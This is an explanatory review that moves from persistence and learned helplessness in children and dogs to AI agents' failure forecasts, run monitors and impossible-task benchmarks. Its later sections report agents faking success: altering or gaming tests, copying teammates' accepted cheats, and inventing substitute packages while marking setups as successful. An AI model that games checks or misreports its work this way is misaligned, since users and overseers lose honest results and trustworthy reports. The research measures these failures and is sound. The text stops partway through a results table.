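Infants might behave in these ways without estimating any probabilities. Perhaps they copy energetic adults, or perhaps watching someone struggle excites them, so they press more.

The infants in Leonard and colleagues' study can't have been copying particular movements, because pulling a frog from a container is nothing like pressing a button on a box. Raters who didn't know which demonstration each infant had seen found no difference between the groups in how enthusiastically the experimenter handed over the box, which makes it less likely that she encouraged one group more. But the infants may have copied the adult's general vigour, or become more excited while watching her.

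The preschooler results are better evidence against both explanations, because an adult who tries hard and fails also gives children effort to copy and a struggle to watch. But the preschoolers were about three years older than the infants, and a child who just copies successful people would behave the same way.

The infants in Gweon and Schulz's second experiment must have been sensitive to who had succeeded and who had failed. All of them saw two successes and two failures, so excitement is a poor explanation of the results, and they weren't copying the adults when they handed the toy to a parent. They could still have followed a simple rule, such as "if it works for one person and not for another, find a person", without weighing how strong the evidence was.

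An experimenter could separate this rule from Bayesian inference by changing the amount of evidence. If one adult succeeded three times and the other failed three times, the evidence for the knack would rise from 4:1 to 16:1. An infant who weighs evidence should then turn to a parent more often, while one who follows the rule should behave as before. The experiments so far have mostly tested the direction of infants' responses, which many theories can predict. Even the result for easy successes fits a Bayesian account only loosely. An easy success suggests that toys work, which is a reason to persist, but it also suggests that they work at once, which is a reason to quit after a few failures. The account could therefore have explained more pressing, less pressing or no change, depending on the numbers assumed.

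### When someone will show you the answer

People sometimes quit early for reasons other than pessimism. In *Knowing when to quit* (2020), Rett and Walker gave 60 children aged four and five a series of picture-search puzzles and then a new toy to activate. An adult showed some of the children the solution after each puzzle attempt and told the others nothing. The children who had been shown solutions, and had come to expect them, gave up on the toy sooner.

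If anything, seeing the solutions should have convinced the children that the tasks were solvable. But it also made solving the tasks less valuable, because a child who stopped would learn the answer anyway. Suppose the programmer would get half the value of a repair, 50 out of 100, if a colleague showed her how to do it. Making the repair herself would then gain her only the other 50, so she should quit after two failures instead of seven, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

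Another possible explanation is that each solution showed a child she had missed something, which made her less confident in her ability. Rett and Walker's result fits the idea that children weighed the value of effort, but to rule out a change in belief, the researchers would have needed to ask children how likely they thought they were to succeed.

### Dogs that stopped trying

The best-known experiments on giving up come from the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped eight dogs into harnesses and gave each 64 electric shocks, which the dog could stop by pressing a panel with its head. Eight more dogs received shocks of the same average length, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks.

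The next day, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box with two compartments. When the lights dimmed, the dog had ten seconds to jump a shoulder-high barrier before a shock began, and it could still escape by jumping after that. Dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on an average of 2.6 of ten trials, about the same as dogs that had received no earlier shocks. Dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed on an average of 7.3. Six of the eight dogs in that group failed on at least nine trials, and five of those six failed on every trial when tested again a week later.

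In the harness, these dogs had usually stopped pressing the panels after about 30 shocks, which was reasonable because the task was unsolvable. But in the box, where they could escape the shocks, they behaved as if they still had no control. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that shocks ended regardless of what they did, and had carried this belief into the box. This became known as *learned helplessness*.

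In a second experiment, some dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the harness. In the harness, they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience, and they later escaped from the box normally. Another group first received shocks in the box that they couldn't control, which did not protect them from later difficulty escaping. Experience of control therefore made the dogs persist longer when escape was impossible, but it also helped them escape once it became possible again.

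### How a low prior confirms itself

The programmer can make the same mistake. Suppose she used to work at a company where she could repair only one bug in five, because the rest were in components she couldn't edit. At her new company she can repair three in five, but she still starts each bug with p = 0.2. As before, q is 0.2 and a repair is worth 100.

| Cost of an attempt | Starting estimate | Failures before she quits | Repairable bugs she gives up on |
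|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 7 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2 | never starts | 100% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 10 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 64% |

Her first attempt would cost 5 but seems to be worth only 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, so she doesn't try. Only a success could raise her estimate, and she can't succeed without trying, so she could encounter a thousand repairable bugs and still believe that four in five can't be repaired.

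At a cost of 3, she makes up to two attempts. If both fail, her estimate drops to 0.14 and she quits. Over many bugs, she repairs about 22 in every hundred, though her starting estimate implied only seven. If she accounts for having tried each bug at most twice, she will see that her starting estimate was too low. But if she records every abandoned bug as unrepairable, she will conclude that 22% of bugs are repairable, which seems to confirm the 20% she started with.

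An overoptimistic agent doesn't get stuck in this way, because she keeps trying and lowers her estimate when she fails, but this can take many attempts. An agent trained only on solvable tasks might start with a 0.99 estimate that a task is solvable, and at a cost of 5 it would quit only after 26 failures.

This calculation assumes that people carry an estimate from one kind of task to another. Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, tested that assumption with 279 people online. In one game, players could hand their tips to a robber or pay to fight him. In the other, they could let a machine break down or pay to try to repair it. In both games, players could apply the programmer's rule for a single attempt when deciding whether to act. Each robber and machine had its own chance of being beaten or repaired, which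 players could learn only by trying.

A model in which each person had one starting belief for both games explained their choices better than one with a separate belief for each game. The beliefs were fairly stable when 101 of the players returned about two weeks later. More optimistic players reported slightly better moods, but the correlation was weak and almost disappeared in one of the three sets of games. Granwald and colleagues didn't give anyone bad experiences first, so their results support a general starting belief but don't show that failure lowers it.

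If an agent is too pessimistic to look for evidence, someone else may have to provide it. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) worked with four dogs that had not escaped shock on any trial in two sessions a week apart. The researchers first removed most of the barrier and called to the dogs from the other side, which was enough to get one dog to cross. They repeatedly pulled the other three to safety on leashes until they began to cross by themselves. All four then escaped or avoided every shock, even with the barrier back at its full height.

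The low-prior account predicts this result, but four dogs is a small sample, and there was no comparison group in which people pulled dogs around without ending the shock. Being handled or moving might alone have helped.

### When a success looks like luck

Helpless dogs sometimes jumped the barrier, escaped the shock, and then went back to enduring it, which doesn't fit the programmer's model. In the model, a single success proves that a task is solvable, so a dog that had escaped once should have tried again.

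Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry* (2008), offer an explanation that Huys and Dayan developed further in 2009. They treat helplessness as a prior belief about control, in the sense of how reliably an action leads to the same result when someone repeats it. In their model, the probability that an action will next have a particular outcome is

(α × B + number of times it has had that outcome) / (α + number of times the agent has tried it)

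where B is the outcome's probability before any evidence. The number α works like a stock of imaginary earlier trials in which every outcome was equally common. An agent with a small α expects results to repeat, and an agent with a large α puts them down to chance.

If a slot machine that can pay 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 pays 5 on the first try, an agent with α = 0.5 gives it a 73% chance of paying 5 again. An agent with α = 10 gives it 27%, only a little more than the original 20%, and would need to see seven 5s in a row before thinking another was more likely than not. A dog with a belief like the second agent's would learn little from one lucky jump, and might well need someone to pull it to safety many times.

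Believing that you have little control also removes a reason to experiment. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she can repair every bug at her new company and a 0.8 chance that she can repair none. Each attempt costs 5 and, if she can repair the bugs, has a 0.2 chance of success. A repair is worth 100. If there is just one bug, the first attempt is worth only 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, which is less than it costs. But if a second bug is waiting, a success on the first shows that she can repair the second too, for a further gain of 75 after costs. The first attempt is then worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 175 = 7, and she should make it. If she thinks that a success would be a fluke and no evidence about the next bug, the attempt is still worth only 4, and she won't try. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* argues more generally that uncontrollable environments aren't worth exploring,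 because an agent can't reliably exploit what it finds there.

Huys and colleagues tested their model on 15 people with depression and 17 without, who chose between slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as though they expected less control, and this link was much stronger after the machines became more reliable. The groups were small, and only the people without depression could win money. The people with depression were also older, but the analysis allowed for age.

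Huys and colleagues also acknowledge that reliability is a crude measure of control. If every action leads to the same outcome, the outcome is perfectly reliable but the agent has no control. For example, a dog might receive a shock that always lasts five seconds, whatever it does.

### Was helplessness ever learned?

Another early finding is hard to explain as a belief. Dogs escaped normally if 48 hours passed between the harness and the box. A temporary physical state might wear off in two days, but it isn't obvious why a belief about control would. The effect lasted only in dogs that had also failed in the box within the first 24 hours.

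Half a century later, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* that their original theory about the dogs "got it backwards". Passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged aversive events. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the mechanism. Prolonged shocks strongly activate serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which produces the passivity. If the animal can stop the shocks, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect that it has control and dampen the brainstem's response.

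On this view, the dogs that could press a working panel were the ones that learned something. The dogs without control became passive because nothing counteracted the effect of the shocks. The protective effect of early escape training fits this view, because the training gave dogs experience of control before they were put in the harness.

Low expectations can still trap an agent, since someone who starts with an expectation of 0.2 makes the same decisions wherever it came from. The revision matters more for preventing helplessness. If passivity is the default under prolonged stress, sparing someone bad lessons isn't enough, and she also needs experience of succeeding by her own actions. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), people became less likely to try to avoid an unpleasant sound after repeated exposure that they couldn't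 control. They recovered when they had control in a new setting.

It is less clear that the revision applies to ordinary unsolvable tasks. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people who had worked on insoluble problems did worse afterwards at escaping an unpleasant noise and at solving anagrams. Insoluble problems are much less stressful than dozens of electric shocks, so they may not trigger the same response in the brainstem. Hiroto (1974) also found that people became more helpless when told that a task depended on chance than when told it depended on skill. Since those instructions changed only what people believed about the task, beliefs must account for at least part of human helplessness.

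## Can AI agents tell that a run is going to fail?

An AI agent can apply a stopping rule only if it, or a program monitoring it, can estimate its chance of success during the run. In tests published in 2026, language models usually predicted that their failing runs would succeed until most of the budget was gone. Researchers got earlier warnings by training small programs to read the models' internal activity or the record of their actions. In one test, though, such a program stopped more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed.

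Most of these tests measure whether one run will fail, often within a fixed budget, not whether the task is unsolvable. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, an agent may run out of budget one push short of the solution. Or it may push a box into an unmarked corner and be unable to move it out. That run can't succeed, but the agent could still solve the puzzle by starting again. The puzzle is unsolvable only if the agent would have no chance even from a fresh start.

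### Asking the model itself

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can forecast their own runs. They recorded a model working on a task, then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, they told it how many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) it had used and what the limit was. The model had to give a range for the tokens it still needed, or answer "impossible". It never saw later turns, so the researchers could compare each forecast with how many more tokens the run used and whether it succeeded.

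The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each worked in four environments: Sokoban, questions that take several searches to answer, software repairs from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business. In the warehouse, the model had to say whether a run could still reach a cash target within limits on time, storage and spending.

In all twenty model-environment pairings, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Within each environment, weaker models were more optimistic. On runs that ended in failure, models still called success feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. They mostly didn't change their answer until the last fifth of the run.

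Someone can be right that a task is solvable and still underestimate how much work remains. The programmer might correctly believe that a bug is repairable but expect to fix it in one more hour when it will take longer. This mistake would keep her working too long even if her estimate of p were accurate.

In these tests, "impossible" also meant only that the run could not finish within the limit. For the software repairs, Lin and colleagues based the limit on the median for each model's runs, so a slow run that was on course to repair the bug could count as impossible.

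The forecasts were still useful. Ending every run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in the models' failed runs and lowered their success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Those savings are surprisingly large for warnings that come so late. One likely reason is that a single answer of "impossible" ends a run. If a model gives that answer one time in five, and each answer is independent, it will give it at least once in ten turns 89% of the time. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on software repairs, and close to zero on the search questions, where most of the models needed only two to four turns and so had little left to save.

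A small amount of training greatly improved one model's predictions on a narrow task. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, positions from a simplified Sokoban and asked whether the run could still succeed within the budget. It was right 25.5% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning on 794 examples labeled with the correct answers, it was right about 90% of the time.

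Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn how to express it. The low starting score of 25.5% gives this some support. Half of the test positions were feasible, so a model that always answered "impossible" would have scored 50%, which suggests that the model often didn't answer in the required form. But the examples may also have taught it what a doomed position looks like. The researchers also trained the same model in other environments, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It was then right only 56.2% of the time on the search questions and 28.9% on SWE-bench. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their score in another.

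Estimating how much more a run would need was harder than predicting whether it would succeed. In Sokoban, even after both kinds of training, only 47% of the small model's ranges contained the true figure. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely, and the model ended up answering "impossible" every time or producing invalid answers. The reward was up to 1.8 for a narrow range that contained the true figure and 0.2 for a correct "impossible". The untrained model's ranges were right only about a tenth of the time, so the smaller reward was probably much easier to get.

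### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain information about its chances of success that its stated forecast leaves out. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, looked for this information in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. After each round of a run, they used a *probe*, a simple formula that weights these numbers, to estimate the chance of failure. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in TextCraft, where the agent follows recipes to make an item, and WebShop, where it finds and buys a product that matches a request.

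They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. After one round of TextCraft, the probe reached 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round, while the Llama-3.2-3B probe was of little use for the first two rounds.

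For comparison, Ruan and colleagues built a second formula from outward signs, such as the probability the model had given to its own words and the number of error messages so far. This formula was barely better than guessing in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth round, when more than a third of the runs were already over. Adding the outward signs to the probe didn't improve the probe's predictions.

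They then stopped any run whose risk score was above that round's threshold after any of the first six rounds. They had to choose the six thresholds together, because the false stops add up. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. With thresholds meant to keep 90% of successful runs, the method saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the tokens the models generated, depending on the model and environment. With a target of 95%, the largest saving was 45.0%.

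It takes a lot of data to guarantee that a policy rarely stops runs that would have succeeded. To be 95% confident that it keeps at least 99% of successful runs, researchers need to test it on at least 299 of them, even if it stops none, because a policy that kept only 99% would still pass that test almost 5% of the time. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs. With so few successes to use as data, the method stopped very little and saved at most about 4%.

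### Why confidence may say little until the end

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for long web searches. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, used a search engine to answer hard questions and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. At the end of a run, that score separated failures from successes well, with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither the stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities had an average AUC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. The models were also far too confident, with an average score of 77% at the halfway point when about 31% of the runs succeeded.

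Li and colleagues think this happens because agents keep changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tried one clue and then another, and its confidence fell from 70% to 60%. Then it combined the clues in a search it rated at 55%, which led to the answer. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes.

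Confidence was almost uncorrelated with the outcome before the last change of direction, and moderately correlated with it five steps after. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The last change tends to come late in a run, when an agent is more likely to have found something that justifies confidence, so the correlation might have risen anyway. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty probably isn't the cause, but being near the end of the run still could be.

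The wording of the question could matter too. In the main experiments, the models rated the chance that their current step would turn up useful information, not the chance that the run would succeed. Li and colleagues tried two other wordings with one model and again found weak signals early on, but both asked for the chance of success along the current path. An agent that is ready to change direction could truthfully give its current path a 10% chance and the whole task a 60% chance, and it needs the figure for the whole task to decide whether to quit. Wu's model of problems of unknown difficulty also separates giving up on an approach from giving up on the problem.

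### Signal, task or measure?

These results conflict with those from the probes partly because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues tested one of their models, GLM-4.7, on both the search questions and a set of command-line tasks called TerminalBench. During the runs, its confidence had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.72 on the command-line tasks and 0.56 to 0.62 on the searches. A command can change or delete a file, so an early mistake may affect everything that follows, while a fruitless search does no lasting damage. Agents also changed direction less often on TerminalBench, in 50% of runs.

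Some signals predict failure better than others on the same task. On GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read the record so far and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, GLM-5.1's assessment had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. In the TextCraft and WebShop runs, the hidden states also predicted failure better than the outward signs did.

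Some of the gap comes from how the two studies measure time. Ruan and colleagues counted rounds, and over a third of their runs finished within two rounds, so the first round could be the halfway point. Li and colleagues measured progress as a share of the finished run and left out runs of fewer than 11 steps. Halfway might be the sixth step of one run and the fortieth of another, and an agent can't know during a run when it has reached that point.

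Neither study tried probes on long web searches. The models in the search study are open, so researchers could test probes on their hidden states. If the probes predicted failure well, the hidden states would contain information missing from the agents' stated confidence. If the probes also did badly, the outcome of a search might depend on what the agent happens to find later, in which case no forecaster could do much better halfway through.

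For now, Li and colleagues recommend letting a search finish and restarting it if the final confidence is low. Of the runs with confidence below 90% halfway through, 64% failed, hardly more than the 62% of all runs. At the end, the same cut-off was right 88% of the time. Restarting with a note that the last answer was probably wrong also gave more correct answers than interrupting agents as soon as their confidence dropped, and took a similar number of steps.

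### Watching the visible record

Many agents run on closed models whose hidden states outsiders can't read. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to predict failure from a coding agent's visible record. Their monitor, also called StopLoss, checks the agent after step 5 and every three steps after that. It estimates the probability that the run will fail from only the step count and the last three actions and their results. If the probability is above a threshold, the run ends.

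Liang and colleagues built their training data from recorded runs on 4,867 software tasks, labelling every excerpt from a failing run as a reason to stop. These labels are crude because some of the excerpts come from before anything had gone wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a more precise method that finds the first serious error the agent never corrected and treats the steps before it as sound.

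Liang and colleagues tested StopLoss on agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, using SWE-bench Verified and part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks. On Luna's runs, the monitor had an AUC of 0.62 on Verified and 0.61 on Pro, compared with 0.49 and 0.45 for the same small model before training. Its AUC was lower on Sonnet's runs, at 0.56 and 0.58, probably because it had learned only from runs by GPT models.

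They also asked large general-purpose models to judge the same excerpts. The table includes the one that ranked runs best, Claude Opus 5 judging Sonnet's Verified runs. The table's last column gives the change in cost per solved task, including monitoring.

| Tasks | Agent | Monitor | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Luna | StopLoss | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | −4.5% |
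| Verified | Sonnet | StopLoss | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | +0.2% |
| Pro | Luna | StopLoss | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | −24.2% |
| Pro | Sonnet | StopLoss | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | −30.6% |
| Verified | Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 99 | 14 of 326 | +34.7% |

On Luna's Verified runs, StopLoss kept 99.0% of the successes but caught only 5.0% of the failures. On Luna's Pro runs, it kept 72.2% of the successes and caught 43.5% of the failures. Of the 70 Pro runs it stopped, 40 (57%) would have succeeded, compared with 68% of all Luna's Pro runs, so the alarm was only weak evidence that a run would fail.

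Liang and colleagues chose the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs on a separate set of tasks. The same threshold stopped 1.0% of Luna's successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. They suggest that longer runs may be part of the reason, because each extra check is another chance to stop a good run. A monitor with an independent 2% chance of wrongly stopping a good run at each check would stop 18% of good runs over ten checks.

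Two of their examples show the limits of predicting failure from a run's record. In one run, the agent was still trying to recover a broken terminal at step 20, and the monitor gave it a 0.955 chance of failing, but it went on to repair the bug. In another, the agent's own tests passed and it was ready to finish, so its predicted chance of failing never rose above 0.550, yet its repair failed the official tests. A rule about when to give up can't help in the second case, because the agent is about to hand over a faulty repair and nothing looks like a failure.

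### When stopping early pays

StopLoss can lower the cost of each solved task even though its alarms are weak, because a stopped run uses no more money. Suppose a set of runs would cost C in total without monitoring and solve S tasks. Let g be the share of C that stopping early saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of C, and r the share of successes that the monitor stops by mistake. With monitoring,

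cost per solved task = C(1 − g + m) / [S(1 − r)]

Without it, the cost is C/S. Monitoring therefore makes each solved task cheaper when 1 − g + m is less than 1 − r, or

g > m + r

A monitor is worth using only if the saving (g) is larger than the cost of monitoring (m) plus the share of lost successes (r). Luna's Verified runs met this condition, with g at about 7.0%, m at 1.5% and r at 1.0%. Claude Opus 5 ranked runs better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUC of 0.75, and its stops saved 16.0% of the cost of Sonnet's Verified runs. But its monitoring cost 44.9% of what the runs would have cost.

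The token savings that Lin and colleagues report don't yet meet this test. They cover only failed runs and don't subtract the tokens used to make the forecasts. If failed runs used half of all tokens, savings of 28% to 64% on those runs would make g about 14% to 32%. The model would also have to process its record again for each forecast, which could use up much of the saving.

A monitor's savings also have to cover the cost of building it. Ruan and colleagues divide that cost by the net saving per run to find how many runs it takes to break even. If a developer pays for 800 training runs and the monitor then saves a quarter of the cost of each run, it breaks even after 3,200 runs.

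There is a more serious problem with counting only the cost per solved task. It treats a lost success as something the user can replace at the average price. That is reasonable if plenty of other tasks would do just as well. If a particular bug matters, a false stop forfeits its full value, V. Stopping then pays only when

g > m + r × V / (C/S)

This condition matches the simpler one when V equals C/S, the average cost of a solved task. The more a success is worth relative to its cost, the fewer false stops the user should accept.

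On Luna's Verified runs, StopLoss saved about $1.55 after its own costs but lost three repairs, so it was worth using only if a repair was worth less than about 52 cents. On the Pro runs, the limit was roughly 27 cents. The programmer's rule gives the same limit for those runs. The average stopped run would have cost about 15 cents to finish and had a 57% chance of success, so finishing it was worthwhile if a repair was worth more than 15/0.57, or about 27 cents. Most people who need a bug repaired would value the repair more than that, but they might still use the monitor if they could restart the task cheaply after each stop.

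### A bad run or a hard task?

Restarting makes sense if the run has gone wrong, but not if the task is too hard for the agent. A monitor can have a high AUC without distinguishing these cases. Suppose half of an agent's runs are on easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and half are on hard ones, where it succeeds 10% of the time. A monitor that only detects which tasks are hard will have an AUC of 0.90, but it will do no better than chance at predicting which runs on the same task will fail.

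*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, to hold difficulty constant. The probes that Ruan and colleagues trained may rely partly on difficulty. After one round of TextCraft, little has had time to go wrong, but the agent has already been told what to make. The researchers tested each probe on tasks outside its training set, so it couldn't have memorised them, but it could have learned that certain kinds of item are hard to make.

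An agent needs to know how difficult a task is to decide whether to abandon it, but to decide whether to restart, it needs to know what has gone wrong in the current run. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) is built for restarts, and its training includes pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task. When it stops a run, the next run can use any partial progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that this saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens with a threshold that wrongly stopped 5% of successful runs.

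An agent that restarts after every alarm also has to decide when to quit the task for good, and a stopped run is weaker evidence that the task is unsolvable than a completed failure. Suppose a solvable task succeeds in two runs out of three, about the rate for Luna on Pro. A completed failure then multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by one-third. StopLoss stopped 43.5% of Luna's failing runs on Pro and 27.8% of its successful ones, so it would stop about 33% of runs on a solvable task. If it stopped runs on unsolvable tasks as often as other failing runs, each stop would multiply the odds by only 0.33/0.435, or 0.76.

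About four stopped runs would therefore provide as much evidence as one completed failure. An agent that starts with p = 0.6 should still give the task a 0.33 chance of being solvable after four stops. If it counted those stops as completed failures, it would put that chance at 0.02 and might give up on a task that it could probably solve by letting a run finish.

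## What do AI agents do when a task is impossible?

AI agents often hand in a false result when a task has no legitimate solution. How often they do this depends heavily on their instructions and on whether they have a way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 faked success on 54% of one set of impossible software repairs, but only 9% when it could end the run by asking for a human.

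Researchers use impossible tasks because false success is easy to spot on them. If no honest solution can pass the tests, any agent that passes them has done so without solving the task. On an ordinary task, someone has to read the agent's work to find out whether it solved the problem or only satisfied the tests.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter the tests for 103 hard programming-contest problems and 349 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. In one version, the model changed a single expected answer so that, for example, a function had to return 5 when the instructions called for 4. In the other, it kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it, like the programmer's test that required both 3 and 4 for the same input. For the repairs, the researchers threw out any altered test that either the known correct repair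 or the unrepaired program could still pass.

Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code that failed the tests. Any agent that passed had either altered the tests or tailored its code to them, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating, and the ideal score was zero.

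GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs with one changed answer. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and OpenAI's o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on contest problems with one changed answer. The agents had no tools on these problems and could only submit code, whereas on the repair tasks they could edit files and run commands. Most models cheated more on the contest problems when given tools, so the gap is probably due in part to the agents having fewer ways to cheat without them.

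The wording of the instructions also mattered. GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the contest problems with contradictory tests when the instructions didn't tell it to stop and report a faulty test, and on 1% with stricter wording that did. A similar change lowered its cheating on repairs only from 66% to 54%.

### What repeated failure changes

Agents in the main experiments could submit up to ten times, and after each failure they learned which tests had failed. This setup is the closest to the programmer's run of failed fixes. On average across the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

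Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after failing honestly. But extra submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat, even if its inclination never changes. The effect of extra submissions was also small. If every run that cheated with one submission would also have cheated with several, the extra submissions caused cheating in only about 7% of the runs that wouldn't have cheated with one. Most of the cheating did not follow a rejected submission, but the agents may still have failed first, because they could run the tests themselves before submitting.

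Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original repair was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. If cheating were a last resort, it should be most common on hard tasks. The result is surprising because failure at an easy task is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the task, so the models cheated most where they had the best reason to conclude that they couldn't pass honestly.

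The agents may have cheated less on the hard repairs because they were less able to. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand a complicated program even to take a shortcut through it. An agent that can't do the rest of a repair will also fail the unaltered tests, so its run won't count as cheating even if it was willing to cheat. A low cheating rate on hard tasks is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

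### A way to stop

In the main experiments, an agent couldn't end the run by stopping and explaining the fault. It had to complete a fixed number of turns, and the program running the experiment kept returning its failed submissions. Zhong and colleagues then added an abort option, which let an agent that found an error in the task end the run at once by requesting human intervention.

On the contradictory repairs, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary repairs fell relatively little. The instructions had already warned agents that a test might be faulty, so the option probably reduced cheating by giving them another way to end the run.

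The preprint *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on contest problems from ImpossibleBench, usually with one wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating and, from the start, told every agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it couldn't complete the task as specified.

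When working alone with the option to abort, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid counted the other 93% as honest whether they aborted or submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, so the results don't show how often agents aborted. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

### Alone and among peers

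Most of the other models behaved very differently in teams. When Vaid put Luna agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The main cause was a sentence telling the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

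After a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing honest failures. When agents saw that six teammates had submitted honest code and failed, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Six failures by equally able teammates are good evidence that an agent can't pass the test honestly, and so a good reason to abort, but some agents evidently took them as a reason to cheat.

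Seeing another agent quit did little to stop agents from cheating. Vaid placed an honest agent's abort note in a record that also contained an accepted cheat, and 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. A warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule worked better. It cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

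These rates may not carry over to other tasks. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used at most 20 problems in each. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on the next problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

### Software that can't be set up

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, studied a more ordinary kind of impossible task. An agent had to set up a piece of software so that its tests passed, but the software needed a package that the agent couldn't obtain, such as one on a company server it couldn't reach. The agent could pass the tests only by inventing a substitute for the package or changing the tests.

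Two existing setup agents, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually invented a substitute and then mostly marked the setup as successful. Adding a rule against substitutes to SetupX's instructions reduced this from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test each remedy separately. The table shows the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent faked a working setup.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
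|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
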